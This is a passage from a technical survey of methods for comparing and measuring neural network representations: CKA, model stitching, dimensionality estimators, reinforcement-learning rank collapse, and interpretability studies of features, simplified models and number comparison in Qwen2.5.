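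Usama and Chang take the higher CKA on hard questions as evidence against the idea that models grow alike because they learn the same truths about the world. Some of the gap may come from the statistic, though, because they used uncorrected CKA with 201 hard questions and 224 easy ones, which is very few for layers with thousands of units. For unrelated activations of equal effective dimensionality, the formula $p/(n+p)$ gives a difference of at most 0.027 between samples of these sizes, so sample size alone doesn't explain a gap of 0.067. But the effective dimensionality could differ between hard and easy questions, and the two groups may contain different mixtures of subjects. The gap varied by subject: it was 0.110 for science, 0.084 for misconceptions and almost zero for common sense. In mathematics it reversed, with 0.76 for hard questions and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest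 this is because mathematics allows fewer correct methods, which is plausible but untested.

They also split each model at the first layer where a probe could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. This fits their view that models encode questions similarly and then work out answers differently. But a low score is weak evidence that models work out answers differently, since two networks that compute the same function and differ only in which units they duplicate can have a CKA of 0.02.

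They also trained a probe on one model to predict whether its answers would be correct, then applied it to the other models. The probe was right 66% of the time, but always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9%. Removing the directions the probe used changed 1.5% of answers in one test, which relied on only five questions, and 5.5% in a larger one. The models seem to share some information about correctness that they barely use, but the probe was so weak that it may have missed the directions that matter.

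Networks that perform better on new data need not be more alike. In *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, Umar and Laio (2026) trained identical networks on separate noisy datasets and compared their representations using nearest neighbours. As they added training data, similarity fell and then rose, and was lowest when the networks had just enough capacity to fit the data exactly.

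### When CKA did predict behaviour

CKA has also predicted how language models behave together. In *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction*, Potter, Eisape and colleagues (2026) had every pair of 23 models, including each model with itself, play four games that reward cooperation and do four creative writing tasks. They measured CKA beforehand on unrelated text, usually about 1,000 passages, and averaged it over all pairs of layers.

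Pairs of models with higher CKA cooperated better. In one game, a model picks a word and gives a one-word hint, and its partner tries to guess the word. The predicted number of correct guesses rose by 66% from the lowest to the highest observed CKA. In the writing tasks, pairs with higher CKA produced less varied work, with no clear difference in quality.

The obvious worry is that CKA merely identifies models from the same developer, or pairs in which both models are good. Potter and colleagues fitted

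$$Y_{ij}=\alpha+\beta\,\mathrm{CKA}_{ij}+u_i+v_j+\varepsilon_{ij},$$

where $Y_{ij}$ is the outcome for models $i$ and $j$, and $u_i$ and $v_j$ allow for some models doing better than others with any partner. The effect of CKA remained when they also controlled for whether the two models were identical, came from the same family or shared a tokenizer, and for differences in size. It also remained when they controlled for a difference in general knowledge. The exception was a game in which players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. There, CKA no longer mattered once the researchers accounted for how differently the two models played.

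This finding is compatible with the failures above because it depends on how the pairs' scores compare, not on the value of any one score. If small samples add about the same amount to every pair's CKA, the ranking of the pairs and the slope $\beta$ stay the same. Potter and colleagues also found the same pattern with debiased CKA. Their result shows that differences in CKA between pairs carry information about behaviour, but not that any particular score means two models compute the same thing. Oddly, the lowest score, 0.106, was between two sizes of the same model, Gemma 3. The study also doesn't show why similar models cooperate. The researchers suggest that similar representations of word meaning may be the reason, because the association was strongest for the early layers.

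### Model stitching and the choice of measure

CKA and Procrustes distance compare activations without considering how later layers use them, so neither can show whether one network could use another's activations. Model stitching tests this by connecting the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B through a simple trainable map, and training only the map. If the combined network works well, A's activations contain what B's later layers need, in a form the map can convert.

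Stitching gives the right answer in the duplication example, where CKA was 0.02. A linear map can turn Network A's hundred copies of one feature into Network B's single copy, and do the reverse for the other feature. The stitched network therefore works perfectly. But stitching doesn't test whether the network supplying the activations uses the information in them. In the earlier example, two networks share a hidden layer but output $a+b$ and $a-b$. Joining the first network's hidden layer to the second's readout reproduces the second network exactly.

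The training goal for the map also matters, and Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) compare several in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*. Training the map to produce the correct labels, or B's own outputs, can be too lenient. They cite earlier work in which networks that relied on different visual cues could still be stitched together successfully. Training it to reproduce B's activations at the join can be too strict, because it penalizes errors that would not affect B's output.

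Their own method makes the test harder to pass. For each training image, they start from random noise and adjust it until network A's activation at the join is almost the same as for the original image. They then train the map on these artificial images. If A and B rely on the same features, the map should come out about the same as before. But the artificial images will lack anything that A ignores, so if B relies on it, the stitched network will agree less with B. With this change, networks trained on different cues no longer looked alike, and networks trained to resist adversarial attacks were less similar to ordinary ones than earlier studies had suggested. The tests used one image-classifier architecture on two small datasets.

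Stitching is also expensive, since every pair of layers needs its own trained map. Computing CKA for all pairs and stitching only the interesting ones is a reasonable compromise. The best measure depends on the question:

| Question | Suitable measure | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Which layers correspond in two training runs? | Debiased CKA, with and without the most extreme inputs | Similarity that comes from the inputs or the architecture |
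| Has a layer changed in its smaller components? | Procrustes distance | The network may not use those components |
| How far apart are two systems when only some of their units can be recorded? | Centered kernel distance | It changes with the scale of the activations |
| Could one network's later layers work from another's activations? | Stitching | The map may hide a reliance on different cues |
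| Do two networks behave alike? | Their outputs, on unusual inputs as well as ordinary ones | Untested inputs may reveal differences |

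## Estimating how many dimensions a representation uses

When a paper reports that a layer "uses 40 dimensions", the number could be any of at least four quantities. These can differ by a factor of a hundred for the same activations.

### Four quantities with one name

The participation ratio, defined earlier, measures how evenly variance is spread across directions. As *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes, it ranges from 1, when the activations vary along a single line, to the layer's full width.

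Effective rank counts the directions needed to make up nearly all of the activations. The version common in reinforcement learning, which Gulcehre, Srinivasan and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of implicit regularization in deep offline RL*, also use, is

$$\mathrm{srank}_\delta(\Phi)=\min\left\{k:\ \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i}{\sum_{i}\sigma_i}\ \ge\ 1-\delta\right\},\qquad \delta=0.01,$$

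where $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of the activation matrix $\Phi$. For centred activations, singular values are proportional to standard deviations, so small directions count for much more here than in the participation ratio. In the earlier example, with one direction of variance 100 and ten of variance 1, the participation ratio is 1.2 and the effective rank is 11.

Parallel analysis is a procedure for choosing how many components to keep. A researcher shuffles each coordinate's values across the inputs, independently of the other coordinates, and computes the eigenvalues of the shuffled data's covariance matrix. Repeating this many times gives a threshold for each real eigenvalue, usually the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank. The researcher keeps components in order from the largest eigenvalue down, stopping before the first whose eigenvalue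 does not exceed its threshold.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on the surface where the data lie, however that surface bends. One formal definition, the pointwise dimension, uses the probability $\mu(B(x,r))$ that an activation falls within distance $r$ of $x$:

$$d(x)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{\log\mu(B(x,r))}{\log r}.$$

On a $d$-dimensional surface this probability shrinks like $r^d$, so the limit is $d$.

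To see how far apart the four can be, take 1,000 points spaced evenly in $t$ along the closed curve

$$x(t)=(\cos t,\ \sin t,\ \cos2t,\ \sin2t,\ \dots,\ \cos50t,\ \sin50t).$$

Its 100 coordinates have equal variance and no correlation with each other.

| Quantity | What a perfect measurement would show | Value for the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | How evenly the variance is spread over directions | 100 |
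| Effective rank | How many directions make up 99% of the summed singular values | 99 |
| Retained components | How many directions vary more than they would if the coordinates were unrelated | 0 |
| Intrinsic dimension | How many numbers locate a point on the surface | 1 |

All four values are correct, but they are computed from the activations alone, so they don't show how many of these directions the network goes on to use.

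### Too few inputs

The participation ratio comes out too low when there are few inputs. Suppose that $n$ activations vary equally in all $d$ dimensions, so that the true ratio is $d$. The calculation for unrelated layers in the section on CKA showed that $X^\top X$ has a squared length of about $nd(n+d)$. Its eigenvalues sum to about $nd$, so the estimate is

$$\mathrm{PR}\approx\frac{(nd)^2}{nd(n+d)}=\frac{nd}{n+d}.$$

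With 1,000 dimensions and 200 inputs, the estimate is 167. It reaches 500 with 1,000 inputs and comes within 1% of the true value with 99,000.

Chun and colleagues derive a more general rule. If $\gamma$ is the true ratio and the researcher records every unit, then under mild assumptions

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}\approx\frac1n+\frac1\gamma .$$

(A third term covers any units that the researcher could not record.) Under this rule, two layers with true ratios of 100 and 1,000, each measured on 200 inputs, would appear to have ratios of 67 and 167. Their order is right, but the tenfold difference has shrunk to a factor of 2.5. If the groups being compared have different numbers of inputs, even the order can be wrong.

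The bias arises because the formula multiplies each activation by itself. When the activations have mean zero, we can remove it by using only pairs of different inputs:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{PR}}=\frac{\sum_{i\ne j}\|x_i\|^2\,\|x_j\|^2}{\sum_{i\ne j}(x_i^\top x_j)^2}.$$

Debiased CKA drops the diagonal of the Gram matrix for the same reason. Chun and colleagues' full estimator includes more terms to account for subtracting the mean, and one version also accounts for unrecorded units. As with debiased CKA, a small bias remains because the estimate is a ratio. On synthetic data with a true dimensionality of 50, the estimates were close to 50 over a wide range of sample sizes.

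Another test of the correction used a Llama 3 model with 4,096 units per layer and 483 sentences in each of nine languages. With a tenth of the sentences, the ordinary estimate was much too low at every layer, though it still rose towards the middle layers and fell after them. The corrected estimate showed finer differences between layers that the bias had hidden. The correction assumes that the inputs are independent draws, so a thousand tokens from ten documents count for less than a thousand independent inputs.

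### One component with most of the variance

More data won't help if a single component dominates. Let $w_1$ be the share of variance in the largest component and $\mathrm{PR}_{\text{rest}}$ the participation ratio of everything else. Then

$$\frac{1}{\mathrm{PR}}=w_1^2+\frac{(1-w_1)^2}{\mathrm{PR}_{\text{rest}}}.$$

*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) reports that $w_1$ is 92.7% at layer 3 of Pythia-160M, a small language model with 768 units per layer. If all the remaining variance lay along one direction, the participation ratio would be 1.157. If it were spread evenly over the other 767 directions, the ratio would be 1.164. The ratio is therefore about 1.16 however the remaining variance is distributed. Effective rank, by contrast, would be 760 with the even spread.

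The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens. If one token in 128 has an activation vector 100 times as long as the others, it supplies about 99% of the total squared length. Delisle and Tan found that the largest component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of the models they studied, which included Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Early MLPs write these extreme values, which draw attention to particular tokens and so let attention heads direct attention where it has little effect. In earlier work that Delisle and Tan cite, removing individual weights that produce these values could severely damage a language model. The dominant component is therefore important, but a participation ratio of 1.16 gives almost no information about the rest of the layer.

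In untrained versions of Pythia-160M, the largest component holds only 3.84% to 4.93% of the variance, which implies a participation ratio of at least 20. The share is only slightly higher, at 5.97%, in the trained model's activations after the final normalization, from which it computes its output. That share allows a participation ratio anywhere from about 17 to 212, so the ratio there would give some information about the other directions. Comparing the untrained models' ratios with the trained model's ratio at the earlier depth could therefore misleadingly suggest that training had collapsed the representation from dozens of dimensions to one. Because the trained model's two figures come from different depths, normalization may not account for all of the difference between them.

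Normalization should matter, though, because the attention modules and MLPs read the residual stream only after it has been normalized, which brings all tokens to roughly the same length. The token that accounted for 99% of the total squared length then accounts for less than 1%. For a claim about what a module receives, it makes more sense to measure the normalized activations.

Leaving out the first token is another common remedy, but it works only in some models. In Llama-3.1-8B it reduced the largest component's share from 97% to 3%, while in Qwen-2.5-7B the share was still 99.7%.

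A dominant component also distorts other statistics based on variance. Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoders on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96% of the variance in its activations but left 33% of the variance outside the largest component unexplained. If an autoencoder reconstructs the largest component almost exactly, the unexplained share outside it is about $1/(1-w_1)$ times the unexplained share overall, where $w_1$ is the largest component's share of the variance. In this model, that factor was about 890.

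### Counting components against shuffled data

A weakness of parallel analysis is that its result depends on the choice of axes. Suppose that activations in two dimensions vary only along the first axis, with variance 2. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are 2 and 0. Shuffling the first coordinate only reorders its values, so the eigenvalues stay the same. Because the real eigenvalues don't exceed the shuffled ones, the procedure retains no components. Rotating the same data by 45 degrees leaves the eigenvalues at 2 and 0, but both coordinates now have variance 1 and are perfectly correlated. Shuffling destroys the correlation, so the shuffled eigenvalues are both near 1. The first real eigenvalue now exceeds the first shuffled one, and the procedure retains one component.

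If $S$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, the shuffled data have an expected covariance of $\mathrm{diag}(S)$, which keeps each coordinate's variance and sets the covariances between coordinates to zero. A rotation changes the diagonal of $S$ but not its eigenvalues, and in models with RMSNorm we can rotate the residual stream without affecting the output.

Karasan measured how often this matters in practice, using activations from four small models with RMSNorm, recorded on passages from financial filings, scientific papers and encyclopaedia articles. Karasan rotated each model's residual stream, adjusted the weights to compensate, and repeated the analysis with the same random shuffles. The number of retained components changed for 1,141 of the 1,200 passages.

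That experiment only centred the activations. Karasan also tested a fuller procedure, which standardizes each coordinate and then uses the retained components to judge whether a passage contains the evidence needed to answer a question. Rotation typically changed the number of components only slightly, by a median of 2 when the original counts had a median of 39, but it flipped the judgement for 26% of passages in the median comparison. Repeating the analysis with new random shuffles and no rotation changed the count for 74 of 1,200 passages and flipped no judgements. Using more shuffles or a different percentile didn't help.

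A better way of shuffling would not fix this. Karasan proves that no procedure that uses only the activations can at once preserve the distribution of every coordinate, work the same way however the axes are rotated, and remove the correlations between coordinates. A procedure with the first two properties preserves the distribution along every direction, and this determines the whole distribution, including the correlations.

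One solution is to drop the first requirement and compare the eigenvalues with those of Gaussian noise that has the same total variance. Another is to avoid shuffling and keep enough components to explain, say, 90% of the variance. Karasan's score, which used the second method, was unaffected by rotation and distinguished passages with the evidence from those without it about as well as parallel analysis did, with a median AUROC of 0.697 against 0.703. The component count from parallel analysis therefore carried useful information about the passages, even though it was not a property of the function the model computes.

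### Intrinsic dimension and nearest neighbours

The usual estimators of intrinsic dimension rely on distances between neighbours. In a high-dimensional space, a point's second-nearest neighbour is barely farther away than its nearest. If $T_1$ and $T_2$ are these two distances and the points are evenly spread nearby, then

$$P\left(\frac{T_2}{T_1}>x\right)=x^{-d}\quad\text{for }x\ge1,$$

so the median ratio is $2^{1/d}$. It is 1.41 in two dimensions and 1.007 in a hundred. An estimator called TwoNN finds the $d$ that best fits the observed ratios. The maximum likelihood estimator (MLE) uses the distances $T_1,\dots,T_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours,

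$$\frac{1}{\hat d}=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i<k}\bigl(\ln T_k-\ln T_i\bigr),$$

and a third method, GRIDE, compares more distant pairs, such as the 64th and 128th neighbours.

Many studies have found that these estimates rise in a network's early layers and fall in the later ones, and have interpreted the rise as the network forming abstractions. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove that the true intrinsic dimension cannot rise. Nearly every kind of layer is a Lipschitz map, meaning that the distance between any two outputs is at most some constant $L$ times the distance between their inputs. Such a layer $f$ sends every point within $r$ of $x$ to a point within $Lr$ of $f(x)$, so the ball of radius $Lr$ around $f(x)$ contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius $r$ around $x$. Taking logarithms and dividing by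 $\log r$, which is negative for small $r$, shows that the pointwise dimension at $f(x)$ is at most the dimension at $x$.

Researchers already knew that the estimates are too low in high dimensions, and usually treated them as lower bounds whose pattern across layers could still be trusted. The theorem rules this out, because the true dimension never rises from one layer to the next, and a consistent bias could not make the estimates rise. The definition is even less useful for language models, because their true intrinsic dimension is 0 at every layer. A finite vocabulary allows only countably many prompts, and a countable set of points has dimension 0.

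An estimate that misses the true dimension may still measure something useful, namely how many directions the points vary in at the scale of the distances between them. For example, if 100 points are scattered over a strip 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, neighbouring points are about 0.01 apart. That is much more than the width, so an estimator will return about 1. If the next layer stretches the width a thousandfold, the points fill a square and the estimate rises to about 2. The true dimension is 2 in both layers, but the variation in the second direction is large enough to affect the estimate only after the stretch.

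Schulte and Rügamer think something similar produces the published results. They tracked the last-token activations of 10,000 text prompts through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. In the early layers, near and far neighbours moved away by similar amounts, which pushed the ratios of their distances towards 1 and raised the estimates. Layer width could not explain this because it was 4,096 throughout, and the average cosine similarity between prompts hardly changed. But the estimates closely followed the entropy of the eigenvalues, which is high when variance is spread evenly over many directions. They found the same resemblance in image models. They conclude that the estimates probably reflect how variance is spread over linear directions, much as the participation ratio does. Their evidence is only that the two curves have similar shapes, and they leave a formal connection for future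 work.

The choice of inputs can change the estimates even more than the choice of layer. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) compared activations for nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B, with 10,000 examples of each. Nouns had a much higher estimated dimension at nearly every layer, but the sample contained over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When the researchers used 25 different words of each kind, with 400 examples per word, prepositions had the higher estimate. The first result therefore can't be explained simply by nouns' greater variety of meaning.

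This happens because activations for the same word cluster together. If a dataset has $N$ examples of $n$ equally common words, each word has $N/n$ examples. An estimator that uses the $k$ nearest neighbours stays within one word's cluster when $k<N/n$, and measures how that word varies with context. When $k$ is larger, it includes other words and starts to measure how the vocabulary is laid out. Osman and colleagues used $k=128$. In the unmatched comparison, a typical preposition had over 200 examples and a typical noun about four, so the two estimates measured different things. The switch should begin when the dataset has $n=N/k$ different words, or 78 in this case. Controlled datasets with 1 to 10,000 different nouns matched this prediction for every $k$ they tried, though the pattern was less clear in the final layers, where the clusters overlap more.

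*Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (Joshi, Bhatt and Modi, 2025) tries to connect intrinsic dimension with a model's answers. It estimates the intrinsic dimension of the last token's activations at each layer of 28 language models answering multiple-choice questions. It also converts each layer's activations directly into scores over the vocabulary, to find where the model could first pick out the right option. In most models, the estimated dimension of the MLP outputs rose to a peak and then fell, and the peak came at or just before the layer where accuracy jumped. The changes were more gradual in the residual stream.

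The match across so many models makes the peak a reasonable clue to where a model's answer forms. But Schulte and Rügamer found a similar rise and fall on ordinary text, with no question to answer, so the peak may just be a feature of the middle layers, where answers also form. Moving the peak and checking whether the answer moved with it would help to show whether the two are linked. The estimates also shouldn't be compared with those for ordinary text, because multiple-choice prompts often all end in the same word, which puts every neighbour in that word's cluster.

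### Effective rank in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning researchers came to suspect that a drop in effective rank, an estimate of dimension, could cause poor performance. In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of earlier play. A typical agent uses a network to predict the future reward from each action, and trains it partly on targets computed from the network's own predictions, which is called bootstrapping. In 2020 Kumar and colleagues found that the effective rank of the last hidden layer often collapsed during this training, and that in many Atari games the agent's score fell along with it. By analyzing simplified networks mathematically, they traced the collapse to bootstrapping.

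Low rank, meaning that a network's activations occupy only a few directions, could plausibly make a deep reinforcement learning agent perform poorly. The agent's network predicts the value of a situation $s$ as $\phi(s)^\top w$, where $\phi(s)$ is the activation of the last hidden layer and $w$ is a vector of learned weights. The survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Luther and colleagues, 2024) explains that when these activations have low rank, the network may give different situations similar activations and struggle to learn different values for them. If low rank did cause poor performance, developers could improve agents by raising the rank. They could also use rank to choose between agents without running them, which is valuable when mistakes have serious consequences.

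Gulcehre and colleagues tested this on a much larger scale. They found the expected correlation between rank and score in Atari games when they used one algorithm, small batches and a few learning rates. The correlation disappeared and almost reversed when they added more types of model and a wider range of settings. Some agents whose ranks had collapsed got excellent scores, and some with high ranks scored poorly.

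Over 256 configurations on two games, the correlation was strong for networks with ReLU units and absent for those with tanh units. Switching from ReLU to tanh raised the effective rank by about 67 on average, and cutting the learning rate by a factor of ten lowered it by about 54. Much of this is due to dead units, ReLU units that output zero for every input. A layer with $D$ units, of which $\eta$ are dead, cannot have a rank above $D-\eta$. High learning rates and small batches produced more dead units.

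Low rank alone therefore could not distinguish the two agents. The one with a very low learning rate had not yet learned anything complicated, while the one with a very high learning rate had learned and then lost many of its units.

Two further results count against low rank as a general cause of poor play. Adding a second training goal with a large weight prevented the collapse in rank, but the agents played worse. Agents that learned by imitating the recorded play had much higher ranks than the Q-learning agents but lower scores.

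A collapse in rank can still serve as a warning sign. Gulcehre and colleagues found that a falling rank went with poor performance only once it had become extremely low, and Klein and colleagues conclude that such a collapse reliably identifies failing agents at the end of training. It is not reliable earlier, because the rank also dropped to single digits within the first few updates and then recovered, with no harm to the agent.

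In some cases, low rank may be a cause of poor learning and not only a symptom. Lyle, Rowland and Dabney (2022), in *Understanding and Preventing Capacity Loss in Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn while playing. They counted the singular values of $\phi(\mathbf X)/\sqrt n$ above a fixed threshold, where $\phi(\mathbf X)$ holds the activations for $n$ situations. Unlike effective rank, this count falls if all the activations shrink towards zero. On Atari games that the agent had not mastered, agents with a low count scored less than half as much as an average human. One agent on a modified version of Pong began to learn only after its count had recovered. Lyle and colleagues also added a penalty that kept the network able to reproduce some of its initial outputs, and this improved scores on games with rare rewards. They conclude that a high enough count seems necessary for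 learning but not sufficient. However, the penalty could have helped in ways other than by raising the count. The conclusion also doesn't hold for effective rank in general, because the offline experiments included agents with low ranks and high scores.

### What to report beside a dimension estimate

A reader can interpret a dimension estimate only with some further information:

- **The exact quantity.** Give the formula, any threshold or neighbourhood size, and whether the activations were centred. "Effective rank" alone is ambiguous.
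- **The number of inputs and how they were chosen.** Repeat the estimate with half of them. If it drops noticeably, use a bias-corrected estimator or collect more data.
- **The share of variance in the largest component.** If it is above about a third, give the estimate again without that component, and again on the normalized activations that the next module reads.
- **Matched groups for any comparison.** Use the same number of inputs in each group, and for language models a similar number of different final words. Include an untrained copy of the network if the claim is about what training did.
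- **The effect of rotation.** Participation ratio, effective rank and nearest-neighbour estimates don't change when the residual stream is rotated. Component counts based on shuffling do, so recompute them after several random rotations and report the range.
- **Training settings, if the claim is about performance.** Show that the relationship holds across learning rates, batch sizes and activation functions. To claim that dimension affects performance, change it in more than one way and check whether performance follows each time.

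## Prominent structure that goes unused and faint structure that is used

Most pictures of a network's activations show the two or three directions along which they vary most. Explaining a computation from such a picture assumes that the network relies on those directions, but it may not. As with the rescaled ReLU units discussed earlier, a property's contribution to the activation can grow without changing the output if the next layer's weights shrink to compensate. Making the contribution 100 times larger multiplies its variance by 10,000.

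Training might still give the most activation variance to the properties that matter most to the network's computation. Researchers have tested this on networks whose computation they controlled or partly understood.

### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained small networks to answer two yes-or-no questions about a string of 32 bits. The easy question was whether one particular bit was 1, and the hard question was whether the number of 1s among four other bits was odd. Each question had its own output, and both outputs read from the same last hidden layer, so the two features had the same role there. The networks learned to answer both questions perfectly on new inputs. But the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard feature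 only about 5%, according to a follow-up paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025).

The researchers tested whether the network used both features by steering it along the difference between the average activations with and without each one. This flipped every answer about the chosen feature and didn't change the answers about the other, unless the change along the hard feature's direction was extremely large. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping those about the easy one. A feature that is present half the time and shifts the activation by a distance $\delta$ contributes variance $\delta^2/4$, so a tenfold gap in variance means the easy feature's shift is about 3.2 times as long.

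The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard feature first, so part of it comes from the order of learning. Another part arises because a network can compute a nonlinear feature in several ways, which spread its variance over different directions. Rare features also explained less variance than common ones, partly because a feature that is present in a fraction $p$ of inputs and shifts the activation by $\delta$ contributes $p(1-p)\delta^2$ to the variance. For the same $\delta$, a feature present in 10% of inputs contributes about a third as much as one present in half.

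The bias sometimes favours the hard feature. With one common optimizer and moderate dropout (randomly switching off units during training), the hard feature explained slightly more variance. In some image classifiers with residual connections, shape explained more variance than colour, although colour was easier to learn. Researchers therefore cannot apply a fixed correction.

### What variance-based methods miss

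In these networks, the first two principal components separate the inputs by the easy feature and show almost nothing of the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues kept only those two components, the network was still perfectly accurate on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. Its accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only when they kept at least four. Training on more easy features pushed the hard one into still later components. A linear probe would easily find the hard feature, but a researcher would have to know to test for it.

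Regression has the same weakness. Suppose a researcher regresses the activations on a list of features. The easy feature alone explains about 50% of the variance, and adding the hard feature raises this to about 55%. The researcher could easily drop the hard feature as a minor refinement, although half of the network's outputs depend on it. Sparse autoencoders may neglect such features too, because they are trained to reconstruct activations accurately and leaving out a faint feature adds little to the error.

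CKA makes the imbalance worse because high-variance components dominate the measure. If a layer has two components, an easy one with variance 10 and a hard one with variance 1, its CKA is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or 0.995, with a layer that contains only the easy component, and 0.10 with a layer that contains only the hard one.

Lampinen and colleagues found this pattern with a related method, which correlates the distances between pairs of inputs in two networks. Networks that computed both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one and very different from networks that computed only the hard one. Some networks trained on hard features even looked more like networks that computed easy features from the same input bits than like other networks trained on the same hard features.

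A measure that ignored variance and counted every direction equally would not solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues point out in a 2025 paper that a network with two outputs can use at most two directions of its last hidden layer. The measure would mostly compare the other directions, which don't affect the network's answers.

The same paper uses homomorphic encryption to show how far a computation and the pattern of its activations can come apart. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data without decrypting it. A simple version hides a bit $a$ by computing $a\oplus k$, where $k$ is a random secret bit and $\oplus$ gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 otherwise. The hidden bit is 1 half the time whatever $a$ is, so nobody can recover $a$ without the key. But for two hidden bits,

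$$(a\oplus k)\oplus(b\oplus m)=(a\oplus b)\oplus(k\oplus m),$$

which is the hidden form of $a\oplus b$ under the key $k\oplus m$. A machine can therefore work out whether two bits differ although its internal states, taken without the keys, reveal nothing about the bits or the answer. Full schemes can do this for any calculation built from additions and multiplications. They are too slow for many practical uses, and the paper offers them as a worst case, not as a description of what networks learn. They do rule out any general argument that a network must represent the quantities it computes with in a readable form.

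### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

One way to test whether the top components account for a network's behavior is to delete the rest and check whether the behavior stays the same. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) shows that the result can depend heavily on the test inputs.

Researchers trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The trained models used a method similar to a hand-written algorithm. The first attention layer computed each position's nesting depth, and the second used the depth to find the matching bracket.

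In an attention layer, each token produces a query and a key, and it attends most to the tokens whose keys have the largest inner products with its query. The researchers projected the second layer's queries and keys onto their leading singular vectors, computed from 1,000 training strings, and left the rest of the model unchanged. With four of the 32 dimensions, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original on new strings with familiar patterns of nesting. On unfamiliar patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Even with eight dimensions, the simplified model failed on some strings nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly.

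The leading dimensions seem to capture coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even. That is often enough for familiar strings, but unfamiliar ones need finer distinctions that account for less variance. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that computing the singular vectors from a wider range of strings might help, but the leading dimensions would still miss a feature that accounts for little variance on every kind of input.

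A simplification can also make a model look better than it is. A simplified model whose second layer could attend only to the highest-scoring token slightly outperformed the original on deeply nested strings.

They found a similar gap in four-layer code-completion models trained on Java functions, where they simplified one attention head at a time. The gap was largest for a head that seems to help copy words from earlier in the text. When they kept only 16 of that head's 64 dimensions, the model agreed with the original on 75% of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61% in programming languages it had not seen. They found no clear gap on Java code nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because real code contains other clues about which bracket comes next. All these models are small, and larger ones may behave differently.

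### A language model that compares numbers along straight lines

In the bracket models, the discarded directions turned out to matter. The opposite can happen too, with a conspicuous shape that a computation doesn't need. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completes prompts such as "The maximum of 60 and 10 is". At layer 13 the activations for different numbers lie along a curve, which shows up clearly in a plot of the first and third principal components. The researchers found that the model nevertheless makes the comparison using straight directions:

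1. At the first number's position, layer 13 represents the size of that number along a direction $u$. At the second number's position, it represents the size of the second number along another direction, $v_2$.
2. One attention head in layer 14 copies the first number's size to the second number's position and writes it along a third direction, $v_1$.
3. The residual stream adds the two, so it now contains $v_1f_1(y_1)+v_2f_2(y_2)$, where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the numbers and $f_1$ and $f_2$ generally increase with them. The directions $v_1$ and $v_2$ are almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity of −0.08, so the sum spans a plane in which both sizes remain readable.
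4. Neurons in the layer 14 MLP respond to particular regions of the plane. Some indicate that the numbers lie in a certain range, and others compare them within a limited range.
5. Neurons in the layer 15 MLP combine these into an overall comparison and write the result along a single direction. The model then uses this result to decide which of the two numbers to output.

The main evidence comes from activation patching. For example, the researchers copied part of the model's activation from a run on the pair (99, 61) into a run on (12, 61). If the copied part controls the comparison, the model should treat the first number as the larger one and answer 12, and this is what usually happened. The answer is 12 rather than 99 because the patch changes which position the model selects, and the model then outputs the number actually there. The table shows how often the first digit of the answer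 changed as expected in 400 test cases.

| What the researchers copied | Position and layer | First number differs | Second number differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction $u$ | First number, layer 13 | 94.0% | not tested |
| Whole activation | First number, layer 13 | 7.2% | not tested |
| Direction $v_2$ | Second number, layer 13 | 0% | 79.0% |
| Plane of $v_1$ and $v_2$ | Second number, before the layer 14 MLP | 81.0% | 94.8% |
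| Whole activation | Second number, after layer 14 | 82.5% | 98.5% |

At the second number's position, copying a two-dimensional plane of the 3,584-dimensional activation worked almost as well as copying the whole activation. But when the second number differed and the researchers scored the whole answer, not just its first digit, copying the plane succeeded 94% of the time and copying the whole activation only 11.5%. Copying the whole activation also transfers information about the digits, so the model produced mixtures such as 30 when the patch should have produced 33.

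The evidence is less clear at the first number's position. Copying $u$ alone usually flipped the comparison, but copying the whole activation, which includes $u$, rarely did. Something in the rest of the activation must therefore counteract the change. The researchers found $u$ with distributed alignment search, which can find a direction that controls the output even if the model doesn't normally rely on it. They acknowledge this risk and cite the attention head and the neurons as supporting evidence.

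Twelve neurons, six in each MLP, contribute most to the comparison. Holding these neurons at their old values while copying the plane made the patch much less effective. The control was to hold 12 random neurons instead.

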